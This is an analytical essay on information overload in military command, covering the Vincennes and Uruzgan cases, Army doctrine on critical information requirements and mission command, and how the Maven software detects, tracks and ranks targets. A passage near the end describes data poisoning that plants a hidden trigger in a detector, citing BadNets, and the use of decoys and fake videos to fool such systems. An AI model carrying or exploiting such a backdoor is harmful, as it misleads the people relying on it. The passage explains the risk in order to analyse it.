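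The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds, using data from chest straps, a microphone and a noise meter. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or 3.1%, were in the range they classed as overload. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so they took the values for visual workload from a model of a different task. This is a serious gap because the commander's job consists largely of looking.

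The strain on the commanders does not seem to have come from the number of robots. During the first 35 minutes on 16 November, with important visitors watching, 16% of the estimates showed overload. Over the rest of that shift, a longer period, only 5% did, although the commander deployed 103 vehicles, compared with 74 in the first 35 minutes. The longest unbroken overload of the exercise lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds and came the next day, when the radio network kept failing and the commander was trying to get 30 simulated vehicles to respond.

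Both commanders said their workload rose when they could not trust the software to choose vehicles and had to pick them one by one. One called this "not only tedious, but error prone". A commander recalled "flying blind" on another occasion, when the team kept giving orders even though position reports were arriving at least half a minute late.

In the last shift, the two commanders worked side by side and divided the town between them. One said this lowered the workload, but the other found it higher because they talked more and it was hard to tell whose orders had caused events near the boundary.

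Adams and colleagues have good evidence that the limit depends on how much each system needs a person, but much less evidence about combat. Both commanders had helped build the system, and a team of safety spotters, battery crews and others supported them. The totals count the different vehicles used over a period, not the number moving at once. Printed tags that were easy for cameras to read stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs, so the commanders never had to tell fighters from civilians in blurred images.

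### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf. All 290 people on board died, as *Reflections on the Shootdown of Flight 655* recounts. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner accurately as it climbed, but members of the crew believed it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them.

According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), 7 minutes and 5 seconds passed between the first detection of the airliner and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes and had less than one minute for the final decision. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats with one of the ship's guns out of action, so he kept his display on the boats and relied on an officer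 beside him for the air picture.

The first error came from an operator who read an identification code associated with Iranian F-14s. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airfield the airliner had just left. The operator had pointed his equipment at the airfield, and someone had to adjust it by hand for it to follow the airliner.

The second error is harder to understand. A petty officer reported several times, shouting by the end, that the aircraft was descending, when his own screen would have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers passed the report on without checking the display in front of him, and later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. The large screens the captain used could not show altitude.

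Overload explains why nobody checked the altitude, since the captain was watching the boats, his adviser was relying on others, and finding the altitude meant looking at another display. But overload does not explain how a rising altitude came to be reported as a falling one. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack reject data that do not fit. The investigators' report also named stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" as possible major factors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*.

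The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. A fuller release of the U.S. Department of Defense report shows that standing instructions required ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and that the regional commander, General George Crist, ordered the rule changed after the shootdown. The crew would have had the same warnings and the same rule even without gunboats to fight.

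Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crist thought it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft was still approaching and not answering warnings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Crowe also pointed out that Rogers already had permission to fire when the report came. If Crowe was right, a better altitude display would probably not have saved the airliner, though more time or a different rule for unidentified aircraft might have.

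### Uruzgan, 2010

On 21 February 2010, a Predator drone crew at a base in Nevada followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan for several hours, while American special forces were operating in the area. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles. The passengers were civilians, and Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US investigation, put the number of dead at up to 23.

The crew had to watch the drone's video, read chat messages from image analysts in Florida and talk by radio with the troops in Afghanistan. The analysts reported children in the group. By the time the report reached the ground force, it described adolescents, whom the troops regarded as possible fighters. Air Force and Army officials later told the New York Times that information overload was an underlying cause. That is plausible, because the crew had to look at both the video and the chat while following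 language in both the chat and the radio.

But the crew did see the reports of children, and the transcript shows that they questioned those reports while looking eagerly for signs of weapons. When the vehicles turned away from the special forces, the Americans took this for a flanking maneuver. The crew had hours to reconsider, so a backlog of messages cannot explain why they kept to their first interpretation. McHale called the crew's reporting inaccurate and unprofessional. He also blamed the command posts above the ground force for failing to give its commander the evidence that the vehicles were no threat.

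## How military doctrine limits what reaches the commander

In Uruzgan, command posts had evidence that the vehicles were no threat but failed to pass it to the officer on the ground. Armies had procedures for this kind of problem long before they had AI, and the US Army relies mainly on two. The commander names in advance the few facts that must be reported. The commander also leaves many decisions to subordinates, so headquarters doesn't need the facts behind those decisions.

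Both procedures appear in the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), or ADP 6-0, its main manual on command and control. This edition still seems to be in force, since Matei and Reed treated it as current doctrine in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (December 2025). The manual starts from the premise that no single person is ever well enough informed to make every important decision in combat. Demanding complete information also does harm, because subordinates spend their time on reports, headquarters has to process the answers, and an important request can get lost among trivial ones.

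The Marine Corps's *Command and Control* (MCDP 6), published in 1996, similarly treats uncertainty and time as the two basic problems of command. Collecting more information can reduce uncertainty, but it takes time, during which what the staff already knows goes out of date. A commander who waits for another satellite pass to confirm the launchers may find that they have gone. The Marine Corps therefore teaches commanders to act on incomplete knowledge and warns that extra information stops helping once people can no longer absorb it.

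### From a question to a report

A commander's critical information requirement is a question whose answer the commander needs for a coming decision. Army commanders can delegate many kinds of control measures to their staff, but not this one. The intelligence officer manages questions about the enemy and the surroundings, called priority intelligence requirements, and the operations officer manages questions about friendly forces. The list appears in a plan or order so that everyone who might come across an answer knows to look for it. The commander also lists facts to hide from the enemy, which get the same priority.

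The staff then turns each question into tasks. In *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIR)*, Barefield (1992), an Army major, gives the example of a corps commander who wants to know the minute the enemy commits his reserve. The commander needs to hear only that the reserve has moved, but the intelligence staff would break this down into questions about the reserve's location, units, strength and supplies. The operations staff would track the rocket launchers and attack helicopters needed for a response. For each sign that the reserve is about to move, the staff picks where and when to watch, and which sensor or unit to use. It also sets the latest time at which an answer would still be useful.

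A report goes up when someone sees one of these signs. Kellett-Forsyth's *Commander's Critical Information Requirements* describes work by RAND researchers, who called this the alarm mode. They contrasted it with the pipeline, in which reports arrive on a schedule and in a fixed format, and the tree, in which the commander asks a question and each answer prompts another question.

A commander who relies on scouts for warning needs to know when they can't give it. During the 1991 Gulf War, Brigadier General Randolph House's brigade guarded a road that an Iraqi attack might use, and his scouts and their radar could see ten kilometres up it. Kellett-Forsyth recounts that House visited the scouts every night and told them to wake him if their equipment failed or they lost communications. Without that instruction, he could have taken silence from a broken radio to mean that nothing was happening.

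Commanders add and delete questions throughout an operation. They should delete a question once they have made the decision it was meant to inform, or when an answer would come too late to affect that decision. Otherwise, a scarce drone may keep watching a road that no longer matters.

### A list for the missile battery

For the strike on the coastal missile battery, the commander's list might look like this:

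| Question | Decision it serves | Report at once if | Lapses when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the launchers still at the site? | Fire, aim elsewhere or wait | A truck moves, or the sensor loses sight of one | The missiles arrive |
| Are civilians in the danger area? | Fire or hold | Anyone enters, or the sensor loses its view | The missiles can no longer be diverted |
| Can a second battery reach the channel? | Send or hold the convoy | Analysts find another launcher or radar on the coast | The convoy has passed |
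| Does the cyber unit still have access to the radar's network, and permission to attack it? | Use the cyberattack or rely on jamming | The unit loses either one | The cyberattack begins |
| Will the jamming aircraft arrive on time? | Keep or move the firing time | The crews expect to be more than two minutes late | Jamming begins |
| Is the ship in range with working missiles? | Use the ship or the rocket unit | The ship falls behind schedule or a launcher fails | The missiles leave |

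The first three questions are priority intelligence requirements, and the others concern friendly forces. The hour the convoy will enter the strait belongs on the separate list of facts to hide.

The first section named about twenty things the commander had to know for this strike, and six remain on the list. Somebody still has to track the others, such as whether the jamming will blind friendly radios, but the commander hears about them only if they threaten the plan. The staff also use the list to decide whether to point a sensor at the trucks or at a supply depot inland.

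### How long the list should be, and who should write it

These lists grew out of an effort to build better computers for headquarters. In 1984, according to Kellett-Forsyth, the Army's vice chief of staff ordered a study of what commanders needed to know. The researchers surveyed all the active division and corps commanders and the heads of the Army's branch schools, and concluded that a finite set of facts was critical to a division commander's decisions. They wanted the databases of the new command systems to contain those facts.

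A RAND team that watched command posts during 12 exercises argued in 1989 that no standard list can rank facts in advance, because a fact's value depends on the commander's mental picture of the battle. The team thought it would be better for the staff to understand that picture, so that they could recognise what would overturn it.

Barefield made a related objection to a 1992 draft manual, under which the staff developed the requirements during wargames and the commander chose from groups of possible items. He believed that commanders who choose from a list have not thought their plan through. He also wanted to limit them to ten items, citing research that decisions under stress get worse as the number of indicators approaches about ten.

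His examples come from the Gulf War. Lieutenant General Frederick Franks, who led the US VII Corps, limited himself to "around six items", above all where Iraq's Republican Guard was and what it was doing. Major General Thomas Rhame, who led one of Franks's divisions, kept to ten or fewer. Rhame wanted to know whether the Iraqis at the front line would put up an organised defence with artillery and direct fire, which would force him to commit his reserve early. His troops met only scattered fire from small arms and light anti-tank weapons, so he carried on as planned.

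These cases show that a short list can be enough to run a large attack. But both commanders were on the winning side of a very one-sided war, so the cases aren't evidence that a longer list would have done harm.

Kellett-Forsyth's interviews with four other officers who fought in that war support RAND's point that different commanders need different facts. Iraq had chemical weapons, but Lieutenant Colonel Pat Ritter read reports that much of its equipment for making and delivering them had been destroyed or damaged, and he led his battalion through the Iraqi defences without protective clothing. House and another brigade commander, John Sylvester, had generally the same information but expected a chemical attack and wore their suits.

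All four officers said they had lacked information they needed. House's intelligence maps showed a five-mile trench in front of his brigade, ready for the Iraqis to set on fire. He was suspicious because the maps showed none of the positions that would normally support such a trench. A drone flew overhead every night to photograph it, but he could not get the pictures. He advanced with bridging equipment and found a newly asphalted road instead. His suspicion was right, and the drone's pictures probably showed the road. This could happen more often in a multi-domain operation, because the commander who needs the information may not control the sensor that collects it.

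The intelligence officer typically drafts the priority intelligence requirements, according to an article in War on the Rocks. That need not be a problem if the commander argues with the draft. When General Scott Miller commanded in Afghanistan, according to the same article, he regularly visited the analysts late at night, often unannounced. Conversations like these can produce sharper questions, which the intelligence officer can use to redirect collection.

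### Mission command

A headquarters can also reduce the information it needs by making fewer decisions, which the Army does through mission command. Orders under this approach center on the commander's intent, which states the operation's purpose, its key tasks and the situation that should exist at the end. The Army wants the intent to be a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels of command below can remember.

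In the missile battery example, the commander's intent might be to get the convoy through the strait tonight, stop any battery that can reach the channel, and spare the fishing village beside the site. If the battery's launchers moved three kilometres, the leader of the rocket unit could find a new firing position without asking headquarters, which would not need to know about the blocked road or the muddy field that ruled out the old one.

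The idea goes back to the Prussian army, whose chief of staff Helmuth von Moltke argued that a commander who keeps intervening takes on more work than one person can do. The Army's example comes from VII Corps. On 17 January 1991, Franks heard over the radio that 55 Iraqi tanks had crossed the Kuwaiti border. Within seconds, his aviation commander, who was also listening, reported that two battalions of attack helicopters were on alert. The commander of the nearest cavalry regiment reported that he had already ordered a unit forward. Franks had not given an order, and he didn't need to ask how many helicopters were ready.

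In terms of Ashby's law, mission command increases the number of available responses by letting people close to events decide how to respond. But those people then need to know what is happening around them, which moves some of the burden of handling information down the hierarchy. The Army therefore wants information to flow to the lowest possible level. The Modern War Institute's *Data Defeat* raises concerns about company commanders, who each lead perhaps 150 soldiers and have hardly any staff to process the data.

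### Surprises

The six questions about the battery cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. If the cyber unit finds, an hour before the attack, that the radar's network also controls shipping in a nearby civilian port, none of the questions will cover that.

The Army addresses this problem with a category called exceptional information, which covers facts that would have been on the list if anyone had foreseen them. People must report such facts to the commander at once, and anyone in doubt should report. The rule is meant to stop staff from ignoring an important fact because it is not on the list, but someone still has to recognise that the fact is important. To do that, the cyber operator has to know about the convoy, the port and the commander's wish to avoid civilian harm. This requires a shared understanding of the operation, which the RAND team also thought mattered most.

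A commander can face so many surprises that a list of expected decisions is of little use. Colonel Gregory Fontenot took an American brigade to Bosnia in December 1995 to enforce a peace agreement. *CCIR for Complex and Uncertain Environments* (Spinuzzi, 2007) reports that he began with questions tied to specific decisions, as he would have in a conventional battle. Within weeks he gave these up because he could not predict which decisions he would face or when answers would come. He asked instead about demographics, economics and culture, and about whether his brigade was having any effect.

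Spinuzzi, an Army major, distinguished four purposes of critical information requirements: keeping the commander's understanding up to date, preparing for expected decisions, assessing progress, and limiting the flow of information. He recommended dropping the last one. He argued that experienced commanders recognise patterns by working with information, so a short list of requirements that keeps information from them also hides the patterns. Ten minor reports of trucks on the coast road may together indicate that a second battery is arriving, though none would trigger an alarm on its own.

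A defender of short lists can reply that the alarm was never meant to be the commander's only source. House drove 15,000 miles in his light vehicle during the war to see things for himself, and a commander can use the tree mode to follow up anything odd. This seems a good answer for a brigade in the desert, but a weaker one for a commander whose battle includes satellites and computer networks, because driving around doesn't reveal much about either.

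### When actions have to fit together

The Army gives commanders reasons to delegate more, but it also says that operations may need more centralised control if they require close synchronisation or combine several effects in a limited time. Its examples are breaching an obstacle under fire, landing troops by helicopter and crossing a river. The strike on the missile battery, with its four-minute launch window, is a similar operation.

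Multi-domain operations strengthen the case for both approaches. In the U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), General Christopher LaNeve, the vice chief of staff, writes that constant observation and deadlier weapons leave less time for decisions. This favours letting the person on the spot decide. But the same guidance lists convergence as one of four elements of land power, which ties one unit's timing to another's.

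The Army responds by varying the degree of control within an operation, and illustrates this with the German invasion of France in 1940. The attack depended on moving a huge column of vehicles through the Ardennes forests on a strict timetable. When lower-level leaders caused problems by making their own decisions about the march, General von Kleist threatened offenders with the death penalty. A few days later, at the river Meuse, the German army expected the same leaders to show initiative continuously, because the aim was to cross as fast as possible.

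For the missile battery, headquarters could set the firing window, then authorize the ship's captain to fire at any moment within it and the drone crew watching the site to stop the strike if civilians appeared. Neither would need to consult the commander, who could prepare for the convoy.

But the captain still needs facts from other domains. The captain cannot tell whether the radar has gone silent because of the cyberattack, though the cyber unit may be able to. A prearranged signal from the cyber unit would solve this problem, but someone has to foresee the need for it. Mission command therefore works best where a unit can see most of what affects its task, which is less common in a plan that combines five domains. A distant headquarters may also keep the authority to approve the cyberattack, in which case the local commander cannot delegate it.

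### Educating officers and filtering data

Recent proposals try to make people better at handling information or to have software do more of the selecting. The U.S. Army stopped treating information as a matter for specialists in *Information* (2023), its first doctrinal manual on the subject. According to Breaking Defense's *'Central to everything we do'*, the Army now wants every commander to plan for information as carefully as for artillery or supply. That includes asking what each action reveals to the enemy, and the practical advice includes placing antennas away from command posts. More people may then notice a danger like the heat from the Starlink terminals, but the manual also gives commanders more to think about.

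Lieutenant General Milford Beagle, who wrote the foreword to that manual as head of the Army's Combined Arms Center, later argued that technology cannot make up for people's failure to adapt. In *Faster Wars, Smarter Minds*, Beagle (2025) proposes education as the remedy: more creative thinking, more training with data, and AI as "additional intelligence" that supports human judgment. The centre cut 346 hours of online coursework to free time for students and units.

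Beagle reports that one group of non-commissioned officers raised its average score on a test of data skills from 62% to 92% after training. The course evidently taught its subject, but the scores don't show whether graduates would pick out the one report that matters from forty. Beagle concedes that the benefits of education may take years to appear and that greater understanding will need more experience. Even a well-educated officer will have the same limits on attention and working memory as everyone else.

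Matei, a communication professor, and Reed, an Army intelligence warrant officer, put more trust in software. They argue that mission command works because information flows unevenly, with detailed data travelling up from the field and short, selected guidance travelling down. AI could organise the data and then use the critical information requirements to pick out what each commander needs.

In one French design, the commander and staff begin with three to five information requirements. Simple signs, such as damage to a bridge, trigger an automatic alert. For harder ones, such as a change in the enemy's posture, people work with the software and can adjust the thresholds if it raises too many alarms. The list of requirements serves a purpose similar to the one it had in 1985, when the Army wanted to know what to put into its computers.

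As evidence, Matei and Reed cite a simulation by students at the US Military Academy in which AI aids cut the time from detecting a target to firing at it from 11.0 to 7.7 minutes. This gain in speed does not settle Spinuzzi's objection, because a software filter, like a human one, would still keep the ten minor reports about trucks from the commander. The software might spot the pattern itself, but a test of that would have to count the patterns it missed.

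A filter also cannot select facts that never reach it. *How the Army Is Putting the Commander Back in Command and Control* (Ellis, 2025) attributes the Army's trouble to data in the wrong place or format. Some of it is in separate computer systems, and some is in a notebook in a platoon sergeant's pocket.

### The temptation to intervene

Better displays make it easier for a general to direct a platoon. Matei and Reed acknowledge this danger and propose to manage it by matching information to each level of command. In their design, however, small units see only what they need while higher headquarters can see the whole battle in depth, so the people most able to interfere would also see the most. The Army tells staffs to display only what bears on the commander's decisions, but an officer who can zoom in on a single truck may find it hard to resist doing so.

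The threat of enemy attack may do more than this advice to keep commanders from interfering with small units. A large command post has become an easy target, and a 2026 doctrine note presented in a video on DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes how to spread headquarters across smaller, mobile sites. Commanders at these sites will have fewer people around them and less reliable links, so they will probably have less opportunity to steer small units.

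Senior officers should sometimes speak up, as the command posts in the Uruzgan case failed to do. A headquarters that sees children in a vehicle has to tell the ground commander, whatever its views on delegation, and it can do so without taking over the operation. When Moltke called the benefits of continued personal intervention "largely illusory", he was writing about commanders who do their subordinates' work for them. Passing on facts that subordinates cannot see is part of a commander's job, and a battle across five domains will involve more such facts.

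## How software assembles the battlefield picture

Before a commander can ask about the launchers on the coast, someone has to find four trucks among thousands of images. In US headquarters, software now does much of this searching, and officers increasingly see the results through the Maven Smart System. In 2024, the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

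Battlefield software detects objects, links the detections into tracks, combines data from different sensors, ranks the results, and shows each user a version suited to their job. Each of these five steps has to discard information, because nobody could look at everything, but an officer can recover it more easily after some steps than after others.

### Detecting and tracking

A detector is usually a neural network trained on thousands of pictures in which people have drawn and labelled boxes around trucks, tanks and launchers. It draws labelled boxes on new pictures and gives each a confidence score, and the software displays the boxes that score above a set threshold. To identify a radar, software measures the frequency of its signal and the spacing of its pulses, then looks for the closest match in a library of known radars.

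Detection software may give a launcher under a net a confidence score of 0.4, and if the threshold is 0.5, the launcher won't appear on the screen. An analyst can still find it by lowering the threshold or studying the original picture, if someone has stored it, but nothing on the screen prompts them to look. False detections are easier to catch because an analyst can see a box around a milk lorry and correct it.

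Maven's first algorithms, which the project tried out in Somalia, examined each frame of video separately. The marks they put on objects flickered as they found an object in one frame and lost it in the next, and they flagged far too much. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a history of the project, says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that analysts soon stopped using them. The team also had to choose whether to mark a person with a box or a coloured blob, which could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder.

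Tracking reduces the flicker. A tracker can wait until the detector has found an object in, say, three of five frames before displaying it, and can keep displaying it through a frame where the detector misses it. This removes random false detections, but not the error of mistaking a lorry for a launcher when the lorry looks like one in every frame.

To follow a moving object, the tracker predicts where it will be, matches the prediction to a new detection and corrects the estimate. Suppose a truck drives along the coast road at 40 kilometres an hour, or 11 metres a second, and the next picture comes ten seconds later. The tracker predicts that the truck will be 110 metres further on, give or take 30 metres. The detector finds a truck at 130 metres, give or take 10. A Kalman filter, a standard method since Rudolf Kalman published it in 1960, weights each figure by one over its squared error,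 which is 1/900 for the prediction and 1/100 for the detection. The detection therefore gets 90% of the weight, and the new estimate is 0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 130 = 128 metres.

Trackers usually ignore detections too far from the predicted position. In this example, a common cut-off of three times the combined error would be about 95 metres. If the truck turned round just after the last picture, it would be 220 metres from its predicted position, so the tracker would start a new track and soon delete the old one. The analyst would then lose the link to the depot where the truck began its day. Software that keeps the raw detections can rebuild the link, but the map shows only the match the tracker selected.

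The shootdown of the Iranian airliner by USS Vincennes may have involved a problem of this kind. In *Criticality of Data Quality as Exemplified in Two Disasters* (2001), Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma trace the false report of a descent to a reassigned track number. Two ships had each given the airliner a number. The combat system recognised that both tracks were the same aircraft, kept one number and gave the other to a distant plane that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received the distant plane's altitude. On this account, the software merged the tracks correctly, and the error arose because the crew didn't know the number had changed.

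### False alarms and a second sensor

When a detector's target is rare, a larger share of the objects it flags are false alarms. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 vehicles along a coast are launchers, and a detector finds 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles. It flags 95 launchers, misses 5, and wrongly flags 99 of the other 9,900 vehicles. Slightly more than half of the 194 vehicles it flags are therefore not launchers.

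This can be easy to miss in a laboratory test. If engineers test the same detector on 100 launchers and 100 lorries, it flags 95 launchers and one lorry, so 99% of its flags are correct.

A second sensor can eliminate most false alarms. Suppose it detects radio transmissions, has the same error rates as the camera, and makes its mistakes independently. If the staff accept only vehicles that both sensors flag, about 90 launchers (95% of 95) and one false alarm (1% of 99) remain, but the staff miss about ten launchers instead of five. If they accept any vehicle that either sensor flags, they miss almost no launchers but get 197 false alarms.

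| Rule | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 90 | 1 | 99% |
| Both must agree, half the false alarms shared | 90 | 50 | 64% |
| Both must agree, all errors shared | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| Either is enough, independent errors | 100 | 197 | 34% |

The gain disappears when the sensors make the same mistakes. Two cameras may both mistake a lorry carrying pipes for a launcher, and two algorithms that learned from the same labelled pictures may miss the same launchers. Testing each sensor on its own would not reveal this, because each would still find 95% of launchers and wrongly flag 1% of other vehicles. Engineers have to test the sensors together on the same vehicles.

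The software must decide whether two sensors have observed the same object before it can count them as agreeing. If an aircraft measures the direction of a radar signal to within one degree from 60 kilometres away, the source could lie anywhere in a strip about two kilometres wide at that distance, which may contain several trucks. The software picks the best match, and an analyst can reconsider that choice only if the system has kept the original bearing instead of passing on a single point.

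Repeated records of one observation can also be mistaken for independent confirmation. Suppose a drone films a truck, an analyst describes it in a report, and a liaison officer enters the report in another database. A system that treats the two entries as separate evidence will assign too much confidence to the sighting. Maven's 179 sources at Central Command may therefore amount to far fewer independent ones.

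### Ranking and display

The software then sorts what remains, perhaps by multiplying the chance that a vehicle is a launcher by the importance of launchers to the plan. If the staff have time to review only 50 of the 194 flagged vehicles, the other 144 stay in the database, where anyone can scroll down to them but nobody will on a busy day.

Maven now also uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. CSIS reports that a former technology chief of the project told Manson these models can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns over time. That might catch the pattern in Spinuzzi's ten minor reports of trucks. But a summary leaves out most of what it summarises, and a model given 194 flags, 99 of them wrong, may find a pattern in the mistakes. The user needs each sentence of the summary to link back to the detections behind it.

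Finally, Maven adapts the picture to each user. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that Maven can restrict data and change the interface according to a user's role or security clearance. This helped NATO members take part in a 2023 exercise. Users can also hide types of data and restore them later, but they cannot display data they lack the clearance to see, and they may not know it exists.

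Manson was told that Maven tags every piece of data so that investigators could trace a decision back through it. The tags should make it easier to find out afterwards why a box appeared, but they are of little use to an officer who has a minute to decide.

### From drone video to a shared map

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017, when intelligence analysts typically watched drone video for sixteen hours a day. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described this to a congressional subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record*. Analysts had far more material than they could watch. In 2022, an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery, so keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts.

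Maven's first product detected objects in video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. A week after trials in the Middle East began, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Years later, in 2024, Manson reported for Bloomberg that human analysts at the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters for rapid deployment, identified objects correctly 84% of the time in tests, against about 60% for Maven. These figures do not separate missed objects from false alarms, so nobody can use them to repeat the 10,000-vehicle calculation.

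Google, an early partner in Maven, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data company, took over the interface. Stanley told Congress that good detectors had not been enough, because analysts were still "swiveling between eight disconnected screens". The Maven Smart System replaced those screens with a shared map. It shows detections from Maven's own algorithms and others, along with friendly forces and supplies, and can send a detection to tools that propose plans and weapons.

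Estimates of how many older systems Maven replaced vary. In a demonstration in March 2026, Stanley put the number at "eight or nine", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). In September, the figure in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) was "six, eight, ten". Specific cases are more certain. European Command is using Maven to replace its old common operational picture, and the Army wants it to automate tasks that soldiers used to perform on the Command Post Computing Environment, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*.

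Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026, before the war with Iran, and more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). On 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at all levels (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). In November, Harper (2026) reported in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* that the Coast Guard also plans to adopt it. The limit on Palantir's contract rose from $480 million in 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion in 2025.

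In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. In August, an official would say only that the department was still evaluating "programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). Whether the Pentagon met the deadline is unclear. (Part of the project had already become a program of record in 2023, at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces its image-recognition models.)

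A former senior defence official thought the new status could affect more than funding. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), the official called a platform for sharing a picture and one for command and control "two fundamentally different things". A wrong symbol on a shared map misleads the people who read it, but on a command platform the software may already be sending that symbol to a rocket launcher as a target.

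### Twenty people and 1,000 decisions an hour

Probasco's study provides the most quoted evidence of what Maven can do. The 18th Airborne Corps developed the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers find, identify and prioritise practice targets, assign them to units and, in the final stage, fire live rounds. The corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff and that many regard as the most efficient in US military history.

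That would cut the staff needed by a factor of a hundred. Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and attended one development exercise. The corps cooperated under a formal agreement and supplied data. But the team wanted to learn how the corps had built the system, and thought details of its use should not be published. The study therefore gives no number of targets, no error rate and no definition of matching performance.

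The study also compares an exercise with a real invasion, in which the enemy moved, hid and fired back. It is hard to know whom to count, because at least 21 companies helped to build Maven and their engineers worked beside the soldiers in the exercises. Some of the work that occupied 2,000 people in 2003 may now happen at contractors' offices and data centres. The study is good evidence that a small cell can run the process, but much weaker evidence that it makes as few mistakes as the larger staff did.

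Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that passing a target from the software to a missile unit took 743 minutes in the first exercise, in late 2020, and less than one minute by 2024. These figures measure how fast the data travel and give little indication of how long anyone spent checking them.

Army leaders hope that Maven will let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. One person working alone would have 3.6 seconds per decision. Twenty people working in parallel would have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 if two of them had to check every target. If one commander had to approve all 1,000, that commander would still have only 3.6 seconds for each.

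At that rate, a headquarters would handle 24,000 possible targets a day, 16 times the goal Carpenter set for his command in Europe. Actual use seems to be lower. Manson puts Maven's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media (2026). The higher figure works out to one target every 17 seconds. Manson warns that the ability to cross-check is eroding.

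If half of the flagged vehicles are false alarms, as in the coastal example, a cell that reviews 1,000 of them an hour should reject about 500. A cell that rejects far fewer is probably not checking carefully enough, unless it has a second, independent sensor.

### How the picture goes wrong

When the software fails, bad weather is usually the cause. Soldiers in Probasco's study noticed that an algorithm became less accurate as conditions changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Others switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. Manson told Hendrix that at sea, spray on the camera lens of a small unmanned boat could stop the software from following a ship. These users could see that something was wrong because they also watched the images. Officers who see only the finished map may not notice that the software's detection boxes have stopped appearing.

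Detectors also perform poorly on objects missing from their training data. If an enemy mounts missiles on an ordinary refrigerated lorry, a detector trained on lorries and standard launchers will probably classify it as a lorry. Before Maven's algorithms could recognise Chinese warships, the project had to collect many new images of them. An opponent can make part of such a collection out of date by changing its equipment.

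Databases also become outdated. In May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that analysts had put a Yugoslav arms agency at the wrong address, and that the databases meant to catch such errors still showed the embassy at the site it had left in 1996. Checking more than one database did not help because they all had the same outdated entry.

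An enemy can cause errors on purpose. Jamming can blind a radar or cut the link to a drone, and a map that keeps showing the last known position will look current when it is out of date. False signals can be worse than missing ones. H. I. Sutton reported for USNI News that in June 2021, public tracking data showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while live webcams showed both in port at Odesa, which revealed that the tracking data was fake.

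Decoys exploit the software's ranking. A dummy launcher parked in the open scores higher than a real one under a net, so the staff look at the dummy first. Army Times reports that the algorithm in the first Scarlet Dragon exercise picked out an inflatable tank, while OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), drawing on Bloomberg, describes a decommissioned one. If the tank was inflatable, the algorithm passed its test by mistaking a dummy for a real tank. A heat sensor or a radio receiver might tell the difference, but the enemy could fool these independent sensors too by adding a heater and a transmitter to the dummy.

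Attackers may also poison the data a detector learns from. In *BadNets* (2017), Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg trained a program to recognise road signs normally, but to read a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit. Ordinary tests would not reveal the flaw, because the test pictures have no sticker. A military detector poisoned this way might ignore any truck with a certain mark on its roof. An enemy would need access to the training data to do this, but feeding false reports to a finished system can be much easier. During the war in Ukraine, Maven sent an alert when members of the public posted footage of missile explosions, and anyone can post a fake video.

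### Errors removed and work added

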